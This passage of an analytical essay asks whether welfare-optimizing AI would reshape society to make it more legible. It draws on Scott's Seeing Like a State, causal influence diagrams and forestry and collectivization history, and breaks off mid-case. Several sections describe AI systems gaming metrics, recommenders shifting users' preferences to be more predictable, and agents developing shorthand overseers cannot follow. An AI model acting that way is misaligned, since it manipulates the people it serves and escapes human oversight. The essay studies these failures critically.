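# Legibility-seeking as a failure mode for AI systems optimizing social welfare

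## Legibility, high modernism and the question about AI

Legibility-seeking means changing a society because the change makes it easier to observe, classify or predict, and not because the change is good in itself. Governments have done this for centuries, mostly to tax and conscript people. The question about AI is whether a system meant to raise a population's welfare would also simplify the society it serves in order to see it better. If it did, it might repeat the failures of twentieth-century planners, many of whom sincerely wanted to make people better off.

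The vocabulary comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the Yale political scientist James C. Scott. Scott began by asking why states so often seem hostile to people who move around, such as nomads and hill farmers who burn new fields out of the forest. He came to think that officials wanted these people to settle for much the same reason that they wanted fixed surnames and standard weights, which was to make the population easier to tax, draft and police. Legibility is his word for what the officials wanted. A society is legible to the degree that someone who wants to act on it from outside can observe, count, classify and predict it.

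### Measures, land registers and the census

A small road in Connecticut joins Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name tells residents where the road goes. Several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott imagines an injured driver on one of these roads calling for an ambulance. The local names never confused residents, but the dispatcher needs a name that identifies a single road for everybody, and the state's name, Route 77, does that. Legibility depends on who is trying to understand something, and in Scott's examples that is an outsider with a job to do.

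Weights and measures were similarly local. In eighteenth-century France a *pinte* was 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.99 in Seine-en-Montagne and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Local units often carried more useful information than modern ones. A family could judge from the Irish description "farm of two cows" whether it could live there, which it could not do from an acreage. But such units were of little use to a minister in Paris who needed to compare grain prices between regions before a shortage led to a riot. The old measures were also open to abuse. Lords lent grain in small baskets and took repayment in large ones, and Scott reports the historian Witold Kula's estimate that the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. People at the bottom sometimes want legibility as much as tax officials do, and French commoners petitioned the king for uniform measures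 on the eve of the Revolution.

Land rights were harder to record. To show why, Scott describes a hypothetical village based on customs he had met in Southeast Asia or read about. Families have the right to farm particular plots in the main season, and every seven years the village redistributes the plots according to family size. After the harvest, anyone may graze animals on any plot. When a storm brings down a tree, the trunk goes to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours, and the twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off. An official could not record all these rights on a cadastral map, the survey used to levy a land tax, because it links each numbered parcel to one taxpayer. Under Napoleon, a French deputy named Lalouette proposed to collect the country's rural customs and enact them as they stood, but his plan never became law. States generally imposed individual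 freehold instead, which a cadastral map could record.

Officials taking a census need to be able to tell people apart. In 1427 the officials of Florence tried to list the state's subjects with their ages, wealth and landholdings, at a time when only a few great Tuscan families had surnames. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, so the share fell with distance from the tax office. The project failed because of resistance and cost. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, was less constrained. He had a catalogue of surnames drawn up, sent each town a few pages of it, and forbade officials to accept any document that used another name. Because the catalogue was alphabetical, the surnames in some towns still begin with the same letter. The new surnames made people easier to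 identify, but the registers rarely recorded what they had been called before, and officials found it very hard to trace property and tax payments from before the change.

### How a description becomes a template

Someone who governs at a distance needs simplified descriptions, because a description that kept every detail would be as unmanageable as the place itself. In Scott's account, officials fix a common unit or category, assign every case to one, and then add up the cases. Each step discards something, but the total can reveal a fact that nobody on the ground knew, such as the distribution of tuberculosis patients by income and district. The American Centers for Disease Control first detected Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS through reports from a network of sample hospitals. Without this kind of knowledge, officials depend on what Scott calls a local tracker, an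 insider such as a nobleman, priest or guide, who knows the place and also has his own interests there.

The description can then change the thing it describes, sometimes because people respond to it. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. The count was a fair guide to a house's size at first, but peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. According to Scott, the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

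In other cases officials enforce the description until it comes true. Under the Permanent Settlement in British India, the people who paid the tax on a piece of land became its full owners, with a right to sell it that nobody had held before, and millions of cultivators lost their customary access. The register was at first wrong about who had rights in the land, but it became accurate because courts and police enforced it.

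Scott also makes a stronger claim, which gives rise to the question about AI. He argues that modern states try to create "a terrain and a population with precisely those standardized characteristics" that are easiest to monitor and manage, which makes legibility a goal rather than a side effect. The political theorist Jacob T. Levy developed this point in a letter to Cato Unbound (2010), comparing Scott with Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that no planner can gather the scattered knowledge on which an economy runs. Levy observed that Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping society to make it more knowable, and that they succeed to a considerable extent, at least in learning what they need for administration.

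### High modernism and local practical knowledge

Record-keeping of this sort is old, and most of it did no more harm than taxation. Scott therefore attributes the catastrophes to a further factor, high modernism, which he defines as a very strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific principles. He distinguishes it from science because high modernists borrowed the prestige of science and technology without the habit of doubt. They also tended to judge a city or a farm by whether it looked orderly, ideally from the air. People with very different politics held this belief, and Scott's list of its leading figures includes Lenin, the Shah of Iran, the architect Le Corbusier, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara and the Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere. He also grants that the early high modernists were often right about their opponents. Popular prejudice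 hindered doctors and engineers who could have saved lives, and landlords blocked better housing.

High modernists undervalued the local practical knowledge that people gain by doing something in a particular place, which Scott calls by the Greek word *mētis*. His clearest example is the harbour pilot. A captain who has crossed an ocean routinely hands over the ship at the harbour mouth to someone who may know only that one port, its sandbars, currents and traffic. Another example is the advice, credited to the Native American Squanto, to plant maize when the oak leaves reach the size of a squirrel's ear. Oak leaves grow according to local conditions, so the advice adjusts to each place, whereas a printed almanac's date that suits a coastal valley is wrong for a hillside inland.

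Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully put it into words. Few people could learn to ride a bicycle from written instructions alone. But not all local knowledge is tacit, since Squanto's rule fits in a sentence.

Scott also explains failure mainly by the loss of local practical knowledge. He points to the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow the official procedures exactly and production nearly stops. The written procedures had never been enough to run the factory, and workers had been filling the gaps with unwritten habits and improvisations. A planner who designs a village or a farm from the formal scheme alone, and so suppresses the informal practices, removes something that the scheme depended on and cannot replace.

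### Four conditions for disaster

Scott holds that the worst episodes of state planning, among them Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages, arose from four things in combination:

1. The administrative ordering of nature and society, meaning the measures, registers and maps described above.
2. A high-modernist ideology.
3. An authoritarian state, able and willing to use its full coercive power to carry the design out.
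4. A civil society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

He says a full disaster needs four conditions: legibility, which makes large-scale social engineering possible; an ideology that supplies the desire for it; an authoritarian state determined to carry it out; and a society too weak to resist. In a later chapter he counts three, combining the first two. These conditions explain how a scheme gets imposed on people who do not want it, but they do not by themselves explain why it then works badly. For that he relies on the argument about practical knowledge.

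Scott disagrees with readers who take his argument as a case against government or in favour of tradition. He says that state simplifications are as vital to welfare and freedom as they are to a despot, and that he is making no blanket case against planning. His starkest example is a map that the statistics office of Nazi-occupied Amsterdam produced in May 1941, with one dot for every ten Jews. The authorities used it to round up people for deportation, but Scott remarks that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them. In Cato Unbound he makes the same point about ordinary policy, noting that a state needs a way to find people with a particular disability to give them benefits, just as it needs a way to find political enemies to watch them.

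Scott does not idealize villages. In his hypothetical village, newer wives who have not yet had children get no food during a severe famine and must return to where they were born. He also denies that his argument favours free markets. He says large firms standardize as eagerly as states, but only when the simplification is profitable. One inspector can check a hundred contract chicken farms for a fast-food chain because the contract dictates the building, the feed and the timetable. This matters for AI because companies build most of the systems in question.

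### Objectives, proxies and learned models

After Scott's death, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared 1960s planners with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who believed that algorithms and objective functions would make the world more efficient and harmonious (*High Modernism made our world*, 2024). Assessing this comparison requires a few ideas from AI.

An objective is the goal that designers give a system, in a form that lets it rank outcomes as better or worse. A chess program's objective is to win. Many current systems take their goals as instructions in ordinary language, but a system told to "make this district better off" still needs some way to check whether it has done so. The question about legibility arises even for a system that pursues exactly the goal it was given, so it is separate from the problem that training can leave a system pursuing something its designers didn't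 intend.

A welfare objective is a goal of this kind whose subject is how well a population is doing. A simple version might be a weighted sum:

W = a·H + b·Y + c·S

H is average measured health, perhaps in expected years of healthy life; Y is average income; and S is average life satisfaction, as reported in a survey on a scale from 0 to 10. The weights a, b and c set how much of one makes up for a loss of another, such as how much income makes up for a lost year of health. Somebody has to choose the weights, and measurement cannot determine what they should be.

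Each of the three terms is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Health statistics miss illnesses that nobody takes to a clinic. Income leaves out unpaid care and often the food that families grow for themselves. Two people who answer "7" may mean different things by it. A common weakness of proxies is that they can describe a society well enough but go wrong once someone starts acting on them. The French window count, also a proxy, tracked the size of houses until people had a reason to change the windows.

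The last idea is the learned model, which a system uses to predict how each possible action, such as building a clinic or giving a cash grant, would affect W. In training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's predictions fit past data, so nobody has to write the rules for prediction by hand. The system then favours the action with the highest predicted W. The predictions will tend to be less accurate where records are thin or where practices vary from village to village.

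Unlike a land register, which has a fixed set of columns, a learned model of this sort can pick up patterns that nobody has named, and this difference could matter a great deal. Farrell therefore leaves open whether machine learning might capture some of the tacit knowledge that Scott valued. He notes that a large language model simplifies the text it was trained on but is not a rule or anything like one, and that it fits neither side of Scott's contrast between explicit technical knowledge and *mētis*.

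Plentiful data do not settle whether a system describes people accurately. In *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, Will Rinehart (2024) cites a 2019 Pew survey about the interest categories that Facebook assigned to its users for advertising. Only 13 percent of users thought the categories described them very accurately and 46 percent somewhat accurately, while 27 percent felt misrepresented and 11 percent had no categories at all. Rinehart, who is white, found that Facebook had given him an "African-American multicultural affinity". But these labels were meant for targeting ads, and the survey did not test how well Facebook's models could predict what those users would do next.

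## What counts as legibility-seeking, and when it is a failure

Legibility-seeking requires changing society in order to see it better. Facebook's labels misdescribed some of its users, but that alone doesn't count, because a wrong label in a database does not by itself change how anyone lives. Historians can look for an official's reasons in letters and decrees, but a learned model may leave no such record. Applying the idea to AI therefore requires a way to infer the reasons for a decision from its structure.

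Legibility also depends on the observer, as with the Durham Road. In *Legibility as a relationship*, MacIver (2020) treats illegibility as the amount of work a particular observer must do to understand a system. A street grid helps a surveyor with a paper map. A system that works from satellite images and phone records might cope just as well with a winding village, but have more trouble with a market where everyone pays cash. So the changes that would make a society more legible to an AI system may look nothing like the straight lines Scott describes.

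### Two reasons to change something

The most useful tool here is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem that shows an agent's possible reasons for acting. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to score well on an objective. The account below comes from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the AI company DeepMind.

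A diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are the quantities it tries to maximize, and chance nodes are everything else, including facts the agent cannot see. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow from a fact into a decision node means the agent knows that fact when it chooses.

The running example is a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its objective. The right amount depends on how active the user is. The program cannot observe this, but it does receive a step count from a fitness tracker, whose accuracy depends on the tracker's firmware (its built-in software). The main arrows are:

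- firmware → step count → calorie recommendation → fitness
- physical activity → step count
- physical activity → fitness

Suppose the program could alter something besides its recommendation. Getting the user to exercise more would raise fitness even if the recommendation stayed the same. Improving the firmware would help only because a more accurate step count leads to a better recommendation. Everitt and colleagues call the incentive to increase activity an incentive for direct control, and the incentive to improve the firmware an incentive for information.

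Both are intervention incentives, which have an exact definition. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing on the basis of what it sees. Let c be a change to the way some variable X depends on its causes, and let V be the utility the agent can expect. The agent has an intervention incentive on X if

max V(π, c) > max V(π)

where the left side is the best result over all policies and all changes to X, and the right side is the best result over policies alone. In other words, the agent could do strictly better if it were also able to alter X.

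A theorem lets us find these incentives from the arrows. We first delete every arrow into the decision that carries no useful information. For example, if the program also received an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone, we would delete its arrow because the estimate adds nothing to the count. An intervention incentive on X is then possible if and only if some path of arrows leads from X to a utility node. A path that avoids the decision gives a direct-control incentive, while a path through the decision gives an information incentive if X also has a second connection to utility through what the agent can infer. The firmware meets this condition because anyone who knows how the tracker counts steps can estimate activity better from the count, and activity affects fitness. Every intervention incentive is of at least one of these kinds, and one variable can have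 both.

The theorem establishes that an incentive is possible, but the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Agent Incentives*. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) found that the 2019 definition also covers changes the agent has no power to make. By that definition, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They proposed a narrower "control incentive", which requires a path from the agent's decision through X to utility.

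The narrower version makes legibility harder to study. Because arrows never form a loop, nothing that a decision affects can feed information back into that same decision. An agent that reorganizes a district now to govern it better later makes two decisions, and most of these results cover only one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete test of this kind for the value of information across several decisions, but it leaves the value of control to future work. The distinction between the two reasons still makes sense for a planner who acts repeatedly, but the 2019 theorem does not cover that case.

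### A plain test

The diagram suggests a test that can be used without drawing one. Suppose the calorie program could observe physical activity directly. The step count would then add no information, so the arrow from step count to recommendation would disappear, along with the firmware's only path to fitness. The arrow from activity to fitness would remain. With full information, the program would therefore still have a reason to encourage exercise but no reason to improve the tracker.

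A change counts as legibility-seeking when the agent would not make it if it could already see everything relevant, including how people would respond to each of its options as well as present facts. If the test covered only present facts, it would miss cases where an agent with a perfect census still gains from making people more predictable.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, arrive at a similar idea from the philosophy of intention. On their account, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. When Alice waters her plants, she intends them to grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start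 the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

Many real changes have mixed motives, and a small calculation helps with these. Suppose a system is considering whether to move scattered hill farmers into a valley village. Measured in units of its welfare objective, the farmers lose 10 because they leave fields they know how to farm, and they gain 6 because they now live near a clinic. The move is worth another 7 because the system can predict the farmers' needs more accurately and so run its other programmes better. The total gain of 13 exceeds the loss of 10, and the system moves them. With full information the extra 7 would disappear, and the system would leave them where they were. In general, if a change costs c, brings direct gains of d and brings information worth v, and these simply add up, the change is legibility-seeking when

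d ≤ c < d + v

The clinic is a real reason for the move in this example, because the information alone would not have been enough. Ward and colleagues handle such cases by letting an agent intend several outcomes together. In their example, a donor gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if only one of these were on offer. The donor intends all three, but not the charity newsletter that comes with them. If the clinic were worth 11, the system would move the farmers even without the information, which would then be a bonus.

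The test is easier to apply to software than to officials, because an experimenter can give a simulated agent the facts it lacked and see whether it still makes the change. A historian can only guess what a Spanish governor would have done with perfect knowledge of the Philippines.

### What legibility-seeking is not

A system can learn more about a society without altering it. In the fitness example, the program would benefit from seeing dirty gym clothes, which are a sign of exercise, but not from making them dirty. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes a more ambitious kind of observation. It starts from Scott's point that states rely on standardized metrics, and suggests that language models could make cultural context legible on a large scale. If that worked, an institution could understand people better without changing them. A system whose only aim is to observe people has no reason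 to standardize them, though observation can still be objectionable, and people who know about it may change their behaviour.

Gaming a metric is also different from legibility-seeking. A system told to raise reported life satisfaction might make the survey hard for unhappy people to find. It would do this even if it knew exactly how everyone felt, because its score depends on the survey and not on their feelings. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case in which the right sequence of moves makes a *Super Mario* game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to raise its score without finishing the game.

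Some policies make people more alike as a by-product. A measles vaccination campaign, for example, makes a population more uniform in its resistance to the disease, which makes outbreaks easier to forecast. But a health ministry that could already forecast outbreaks perfectly would still vaccinate, so uniformity is not the purpose of the campaign.

Legibility-seeking is harder to separate from changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study systems that choose what to show people online, and argue that those trained on long-run results have an incentive to shift users' preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". If a system steers users towards content that is cheaper to supply, that isn't legibility-seeking, because it would do the same with perfect knowledge of their tastes. But tastes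 can also be easier to satisfy because they are easier to guess, and shifting users towards those tastes is legibility-seeking applied to individual minds. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the point that a recommender predicts better if it makes its users more predictable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues likewise suggest that a recommender might stir up strong emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. In a simpler, related behavior, learning agents in some experiments immobilize things they cannot predict.

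AI researchers also use "legibility" in nearly the reverse sense, to mean how well humans can understand AI systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents working together may develop compressed signals and shorthand that people cannot follow. This problem is separate from legibility-seeking, because a system could standardize a town's customs or leave them alone whether or not people can follow its reasoning. Legibility-seeking also differs from the "legibility trap" in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), which arises when public agencies can account only for what they have recorded. That problem comes from what an agency leaves out of its documents, and it can occur even if the agency has changed nothing outside them.

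### Hard cases

Permanent surnames are among the clearest historical examples. An official who could recognize every taxpayer would have had no reason to rename anyone. The official's purpose in wanting the information doesn't change the result of the test. According to Scott's essay in Cato Unbound, the United States imposed English-style surnames on Native Americans alongside property deeds, as part of an effort to seize most tribal land, while Canada imposed them on the Inuit as its health and welfare agencies moved in. Both policies were legibility-seeking, but whether either was a failure is a separate question.

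A change can also make things more legible to people other than the agent. Suppose a state's computers can already locate every house, but the state renumbers its roads because ambulance drivers need signs they can read. For the state this is a direct benefit, so the test classifies the change as ordinary public service. The classification therefore depends on who is making the decision and what that agent already knows.

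A disease register mostly records cases that doctors are already treating, and to that extent it only observes society. But it also requires doctors to report cases, and anyone who counts that as changing society can call the register a mild and usually welcome form of legibility-seeking. A more serious case would be a health authority that made all patients attend one clinic, with no better treatment, so that their records were in one place. If the authority already had the records, it would let patients keep their own doctors. Quarantine is different because it slows the spread of infection even when the authority knows about every case.

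Streets altered for driverless cars are harder to classify. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the wider practice of altering environments to suit machines "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach, and *Enveloping the World* (Floridi, 2013) gives the dishwasher as an example of a machine with its envelope built in. Floridi argues that digital technology is now extending envelopes over much of ordinary life, and he asks whether people will have to adjust to the machines because nothing else works. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Floridi, 2019) contrasts a car that can read any road sign in snow, fog or city rain, which he thinks possible in theory, with an airport that replaces its signs with radio transmitters, which he thinks feasible in practice.

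The transmitters are legibility-seeking by the test, since they would be pointless for a car that could already read every sign. A dedicated lane is only partly legibility-seeking. It spares the car from having to predict pedestrians, but it also prevents collisions that even a car with perfect foresight could not avoid, because cars take time to stop. Some enveloping has little to do with information, such as the box of a dishwasher, which keeps the plates where the water can reach them.

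Some engineers openly recommend such changes. The essay *Codesign for Legibility (to AI and Everyone Else)* proposes roads more like subway tunnels, programming languages in which AI can spot bugs more easily, and less use of natural language between AI agents. Its best precedent is the web API, an interface that lets one program use another's services without interpreting a page designed for people. Website owners added these interfaces and kept the pages for human visitors, which made the web much more useful to machines with little or no loss to the visitors.

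The alternative is to improve the model and leave the street unchanged. Waymo updated its software during a six-week recall after its driverless cars handled freeway construction zones badly (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). California later barred the cars from its freeways after they drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A better model is not always ready when a company wants to operate, so altering the road may look attractive in the meantime.

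The last case is a benefit that people can receive only through a bank account. The United States has been phasing out paper cheques for federal payments since September 2025. In *Social Security To Fully Transition To Electronic Payments* (2026), the Social Security Administration cites efficiency, cost and security, and says paper cheques are 16 times more likely to be lost, stolen, altered or returned as undeliverable. A government would have the same reasons to switch even if it already knew everything about its pensioners, so on the stated grounds this is not legibility-seeking. The switch can still hurt people without a checking or savings account, who cannot use direct deposit, as Consumers' Checkbook notes in *Federal Government Will Stop Issuing Paper Checks*. *The Federal Government Will Transition Away from Paper Checks to Electronic Payments* lists prepaid cards as another way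 to receive the money, which makes the requirement less strict.

An agency could impose the same rule to inspect what claimants spend. Its stated reasons would not reliably reveal this motive, but its behaviour might. If the agency rejected another payment method that was just as cheap and safe but left no record of spending, that would be good evidence that it wanted the record.

### Three grounds for calling it a failure

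Nothing so far makes legibility-seeking a mistake. The farmers' move produced a net gain of 3 units by the system's own calculation, and if that calculation was correct and complete, many people would approve of the move. A critic has to explain what went wrong, and there are three different explanations to consider.

One is that the objective omitted a loss. The farmers may have cared about living near relatives, or about a hillside where their parents are buried, and the objective may have no term for either. The true loss might then be 15, and the system would not detect this. Scott's essay gives the example of foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, who treated a forest as a source of timber revenue and replanted it with rows of a single species that were easier to count and manage. Villagers had used the old forest for fodder, thatch, bedding and medicines, but these uses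 brought the crown little or no revenue, and the plans left them out. More data about timber would not have corrected this omission. A theorem also gives conditions under which pursuing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off overall.

Another possible fault is overconfidence in the model, where the objective includes the loss but the agent underestimates it. The foresters did care about timber, and their yields were steady for nearly a century. Then growth declined, because the old forest had built up the soil and the new one could not maintain it. Levy, in his letter to Cato Unbound, connects Scott's planners with Adam Smith's "man of system", who imagines he can arrange people like pieces on a chessboard and forgets that each has "a principle of motion of its own". A learned model can make the same error when it recommends a change with no close precedent, since its training data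 contain little about what would follow. If the agent keeps measuring the right thing, it can discover that it was wrong, although in a forest this might take a hundred years. It could not discover the loss from its score if the objective omitted it.

The third ground is that the agent wronged people even though their measured welfare rose. Perhaps they never agreed to move, or had a right to live in a way that officials found hard to follow. Levy notes that many people, not only the rich guarding their incomes, have sought to escape the state's sight and valued the freedom this gave them. He also notes that this is contested. When Canada's government proposed in 2010 to make the long census form optional, most of his friends among Canadian social scientists were outraged, because they thought good policy required the state to see people very thoroughly.

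The third ground is independent of the other two only for people who accept that some claims are not quantities to be traded against others. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters will reply that if people value privacy or a say in where they live, the designers should add a term for it to the objective. But a term in a sum can always be outweighed, so the system would still override a family's refusal whenever the gains elsewhere were large enough. A person who believes in a right to refuse denies that such gains justify overriding it.

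This matters for judging a very capable system. Suppose it counts every loss, predicts each one correctly, and still moves the farmers because the gains are greater. The only remaining objection is that it wronged them. Harvest figures and death rates can show that a planner left something out or misjudged the consequences, but not whether it was entitled to impose the change.

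## Four planned societies and what went wrong in each

Figures of this kind exist for four of Scott's best-known cases, though their quality varies: German forestry, Soviet collectivization, the *ujamaa* villages of Tanzania, and the city of Brasília. In each case planners made something more uniform, and the results ranged from disappointing to catastrophic. But a plan can go wrong because the planners lacked information, because officials gained by hiding failure, because the state used force, or because nobody was trying to raise welfare. A well-meaning AI system might lack information without having any of the other problems, so it matters which problem caused the harm.

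### Scientific forestry in Germany

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber for their treasuries and feared that wood was running short. The traditional method was to divide a forest into one plot for each year a tree takes to mature, and to cut one plot a year. This method wrongly assumed that plots of equal size held equal amounts of wood.

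Scott describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried to measure the wood more precisely. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and tagged every tree with a nail in one of five colours, depending on its size. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could work out how many trees there were of each size from the nails left over. Mathematicians then drew up tables of the volume of saleable wood in a standard tree of each size. With these tables and some field tests, a forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest.

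The foresters then went from observing the forest to making it resemble the tables. They planted rows of a single species, cleared the underbrush, and kept all the trees in a stand the same age. A chief forester could now plan decades of felling from an office, and inexperienced crews could do the work by following written rules. Experiments became easier too, because anyone testing a fertilizer no longer had to allow for differences in age and species.

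Legibility-seeking only partly explains why foresters planted Norway spruce in even-aged rows. Spruce grew fast and sold well, and foresters first planted it to restore woodland that earlier felling had exhausted. Scott says the profits from the first crop were so large that few people tried to bring the mixed forest back. A forester who already had full information about every tree might still have chosen spruce for the money. The rows and equal ages made felling cheaper as well as making the trees easier to count.

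The first crop took about eighty years to mature. It was a success for the treasury, reversing the decline in the domestic wood supply and raising the return on forest land. Villagers lost the uses of the forest that the plans had left out, but many ignored the rules and kept grazing animals, taking firewood and making charcoal in forests too large to police.

### The disputed fall in spruce yields

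Foresters grade the quality of timber land by site class. According to a passage Scott quotes, pure spruce commonly dropped by one or two site classes within two or three generations of trees, equivalent to "a production loss of 20 to 30 percent". Scott attributes this mainly to exhausted soil.

The decline was real in some places. Wiedemann (1925), in *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen*, investigated failing spruce growth at middle and low altitudes for the finance ministry of Saxony, which owned the trees and paid for the study. In *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, the forestry professor Julian Evans reports from Wiedemann's 1923 work that second- and third-generation stands had fallen by two quality classes in 8 percent of plantations. Evans says it is now clear that this happened mainly because foresters had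 planted spruce on unsuitable sites.

Results elsewhere in Europe were mostly better. Evans found no great change between generations in Denmark, faster growth in the second generation in Sweden, and second-generation forests in the Netherlands that generally grew 30 percent faster than the first. In Saxony itself, young spruce now grows more vigorously than comparable stands did 50 or 100 years ago. FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review that draws on much of the same research, concludes that later studies did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany, and notes that the older data may come disproportionately from places where someone had already noticed trouble.

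Faster growth today does not prove that spruce left the soil unharmed. Pretzsch and del Río attribute recent changes in growth to climate and airborne deposits rather than to forest management. Nitrogen from traffic and farming, for example, may be fertilizing trees on soil that would otherwise support less growth. In *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022), Axer, Kluckow and Wagner cite numerous studies that found the topsoil under spruce and pine had become more acidic and lost nutrients. They also accept that spruce growth declined after repeated crops, and that storms and insects caused widespread damage in large stands of a single age.

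The villagers' own practices had also harmed the soil. For generations they had raked up fallen leaves and needles, which kept nutrients from returning to the ground. In *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, the botanist Otto Kandler cites a 1920 report by a former head of Bavaria's forest administration, who estimated that litter raking had cut timber production in the state forests by 20 to 30 percent. Scott quotes the same range for a loss with a different cause. Axer and colleagues likewise say that litter removal, grazing and excessive felling had degraded German forests in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and that the large-scale planting of conifers was partly a response.

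Historians disagree about how badly the old system worked. Joachim Radkau regards the feared wood shortage as an institutional crisis rather than an ecological one, according to Jared Farmer's review of his history of wood (excerpted in *Farmer reviews Radkau*, Environment, Law, and History, 2013). Before the state foresters took over, local courts and customary rights had regulated who could graze animals and cut wood, and on this view the officials destroyed rules that worked.

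Repeated spruce crops probably reduced growth by 20 to 30 percent on some badly chosen sites, but there is no good evidence for the common claim that second-generation yields fell by that much across Germany. Foresters also did not always have to return to mixed forest to reverse a decline of this size. In South Australia, second-generation pine grew about 30 percent less than the first in most of the state's forests. Researchers traced this to weeds and to the loss of organic matter during felling and replanting. Foresters corrected both and planted better stock, and according to Evans the later pine crops outgrew the first.

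The German word *Waldsterben* (forest death) became common because of pollution, more than a century after the first spruce plantations. Scott gives the popular but mistaken account that the term entered German to describe the worst cases of failing spruce forest. Kandler dates it to the early 1980s, when several scientists claimed that air pollution was killing trees of every species. In *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981), Der Spiegel brought the idea to a wide public and blamed acid rain. According to a press article reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Media Warns of "Forest Dieback and Acid Rain"* (1983), environmentalists had warned of forest death since the mid-1960s, so the worry may be older than the word.

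The predicted mass death did not happen either. Kandler reports that annual surveys from 1984 to 1992 showed no steep rise in damage, and that from 1987 the two main broadleaved species were in worse condition than the conifers. German spruce has since suffered a severe dieback, which the journalist Gabriel Popkin attributes to climate change in a *Science* article excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022). Popkin describes a couple whose hillside of neatly arranged spruce was covered in brambles within four years. Scott's warning that uniform stands are fragile therefore has better support than his figure for lost growth.

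### Why the foresters were slow to correct the mistake

Foresters were less united than Scott's account suggests. *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures* (Jönsson, 2024) reports that some were already warning in the 1880s that German plantations of a single species would suffer disease and exhausted soil. The paper focuses on the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman, who called pure conifer plantings on old beech land in southern Sweden "abominations". Hesselman wanted the highest sustainable yield, not conservation. He shared that goal with the foresters who planted single species, but he recommended mixed stands because he had studied the soil and understood it better.

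German forests also never came under central administration except in the Nazi period and in communist East Germany, according to the forest historians Hölzl and Oosthoek in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*. Scott's comparison of the planted forest to an army under one commander may fit an individual estate, but it doesn't fit the country.

Some foresters changed course, putting up nest boxes to replace the hollow trees they had removed and raising ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after. In the 1920s, foresters in Saxony's Ore Mountains planted circles of beech, 10 to 25 metres across, inside spruce stands to restore the soil. Axer and colleagues examined six of these sites about a century later and found that the beeches had improved the layer of decaying leaves and needles within about 40 metres. Young beeches grew as far as 69 metres away.

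Missing information best explains the loss of timber. Foresters knew little about how soil, fungi and insects kept trees growing, and an experiment took eighty years to produce a result. The villagers' loss had a different cause. Officials knew that villagers used the forest, since they worked hard to keep them out, but the treasury's aim was revenue.

### Soviet collectivization

The Soviet government launched mass collectivization at the end of 1929. It wanted grain to feed the cities and to export to pay for machinery, but peasants had been unwilling to sell enough at the low prices it offered. In July 1928 Stalin had told the party's Central Committee that peasants would have to pay something like a tribute to finance industry.

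The planners also believed that large farms were more modern. Their model was partly American, and Scott titles his chapter "Soviet Collectivization, Capitalist Dream". Notes on the book at the blog Scattered Thoughts describe the goal as doing for farming what the assembly line had done for manufacturing. In 1928 three American specialists planned a 500,000-acre Soviet wheat farm in a Chicago hotel room, far from the land it would occupy.

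Over the following years, officials merged most of the country's roughly 25 million peasant farms into about 250,000 collectives. Each collective had a sowing plan and a quota of grain to deliver. The state could take its share at the threshing floor, before the farmers received theirs, instead of bargaining with millions of households or searching their barns.

Officials could then see how much grain they had taken but knew much less about how much there was. The plans treated very different soils and farmers as interchangeable, and pressure from above led local officials to deny failures. From 1933 statisticians estimated the crop while it was still in the field. They did not subtract the grain that spilled or rotted before it reached a barn, so the official harvest figures were much too high.

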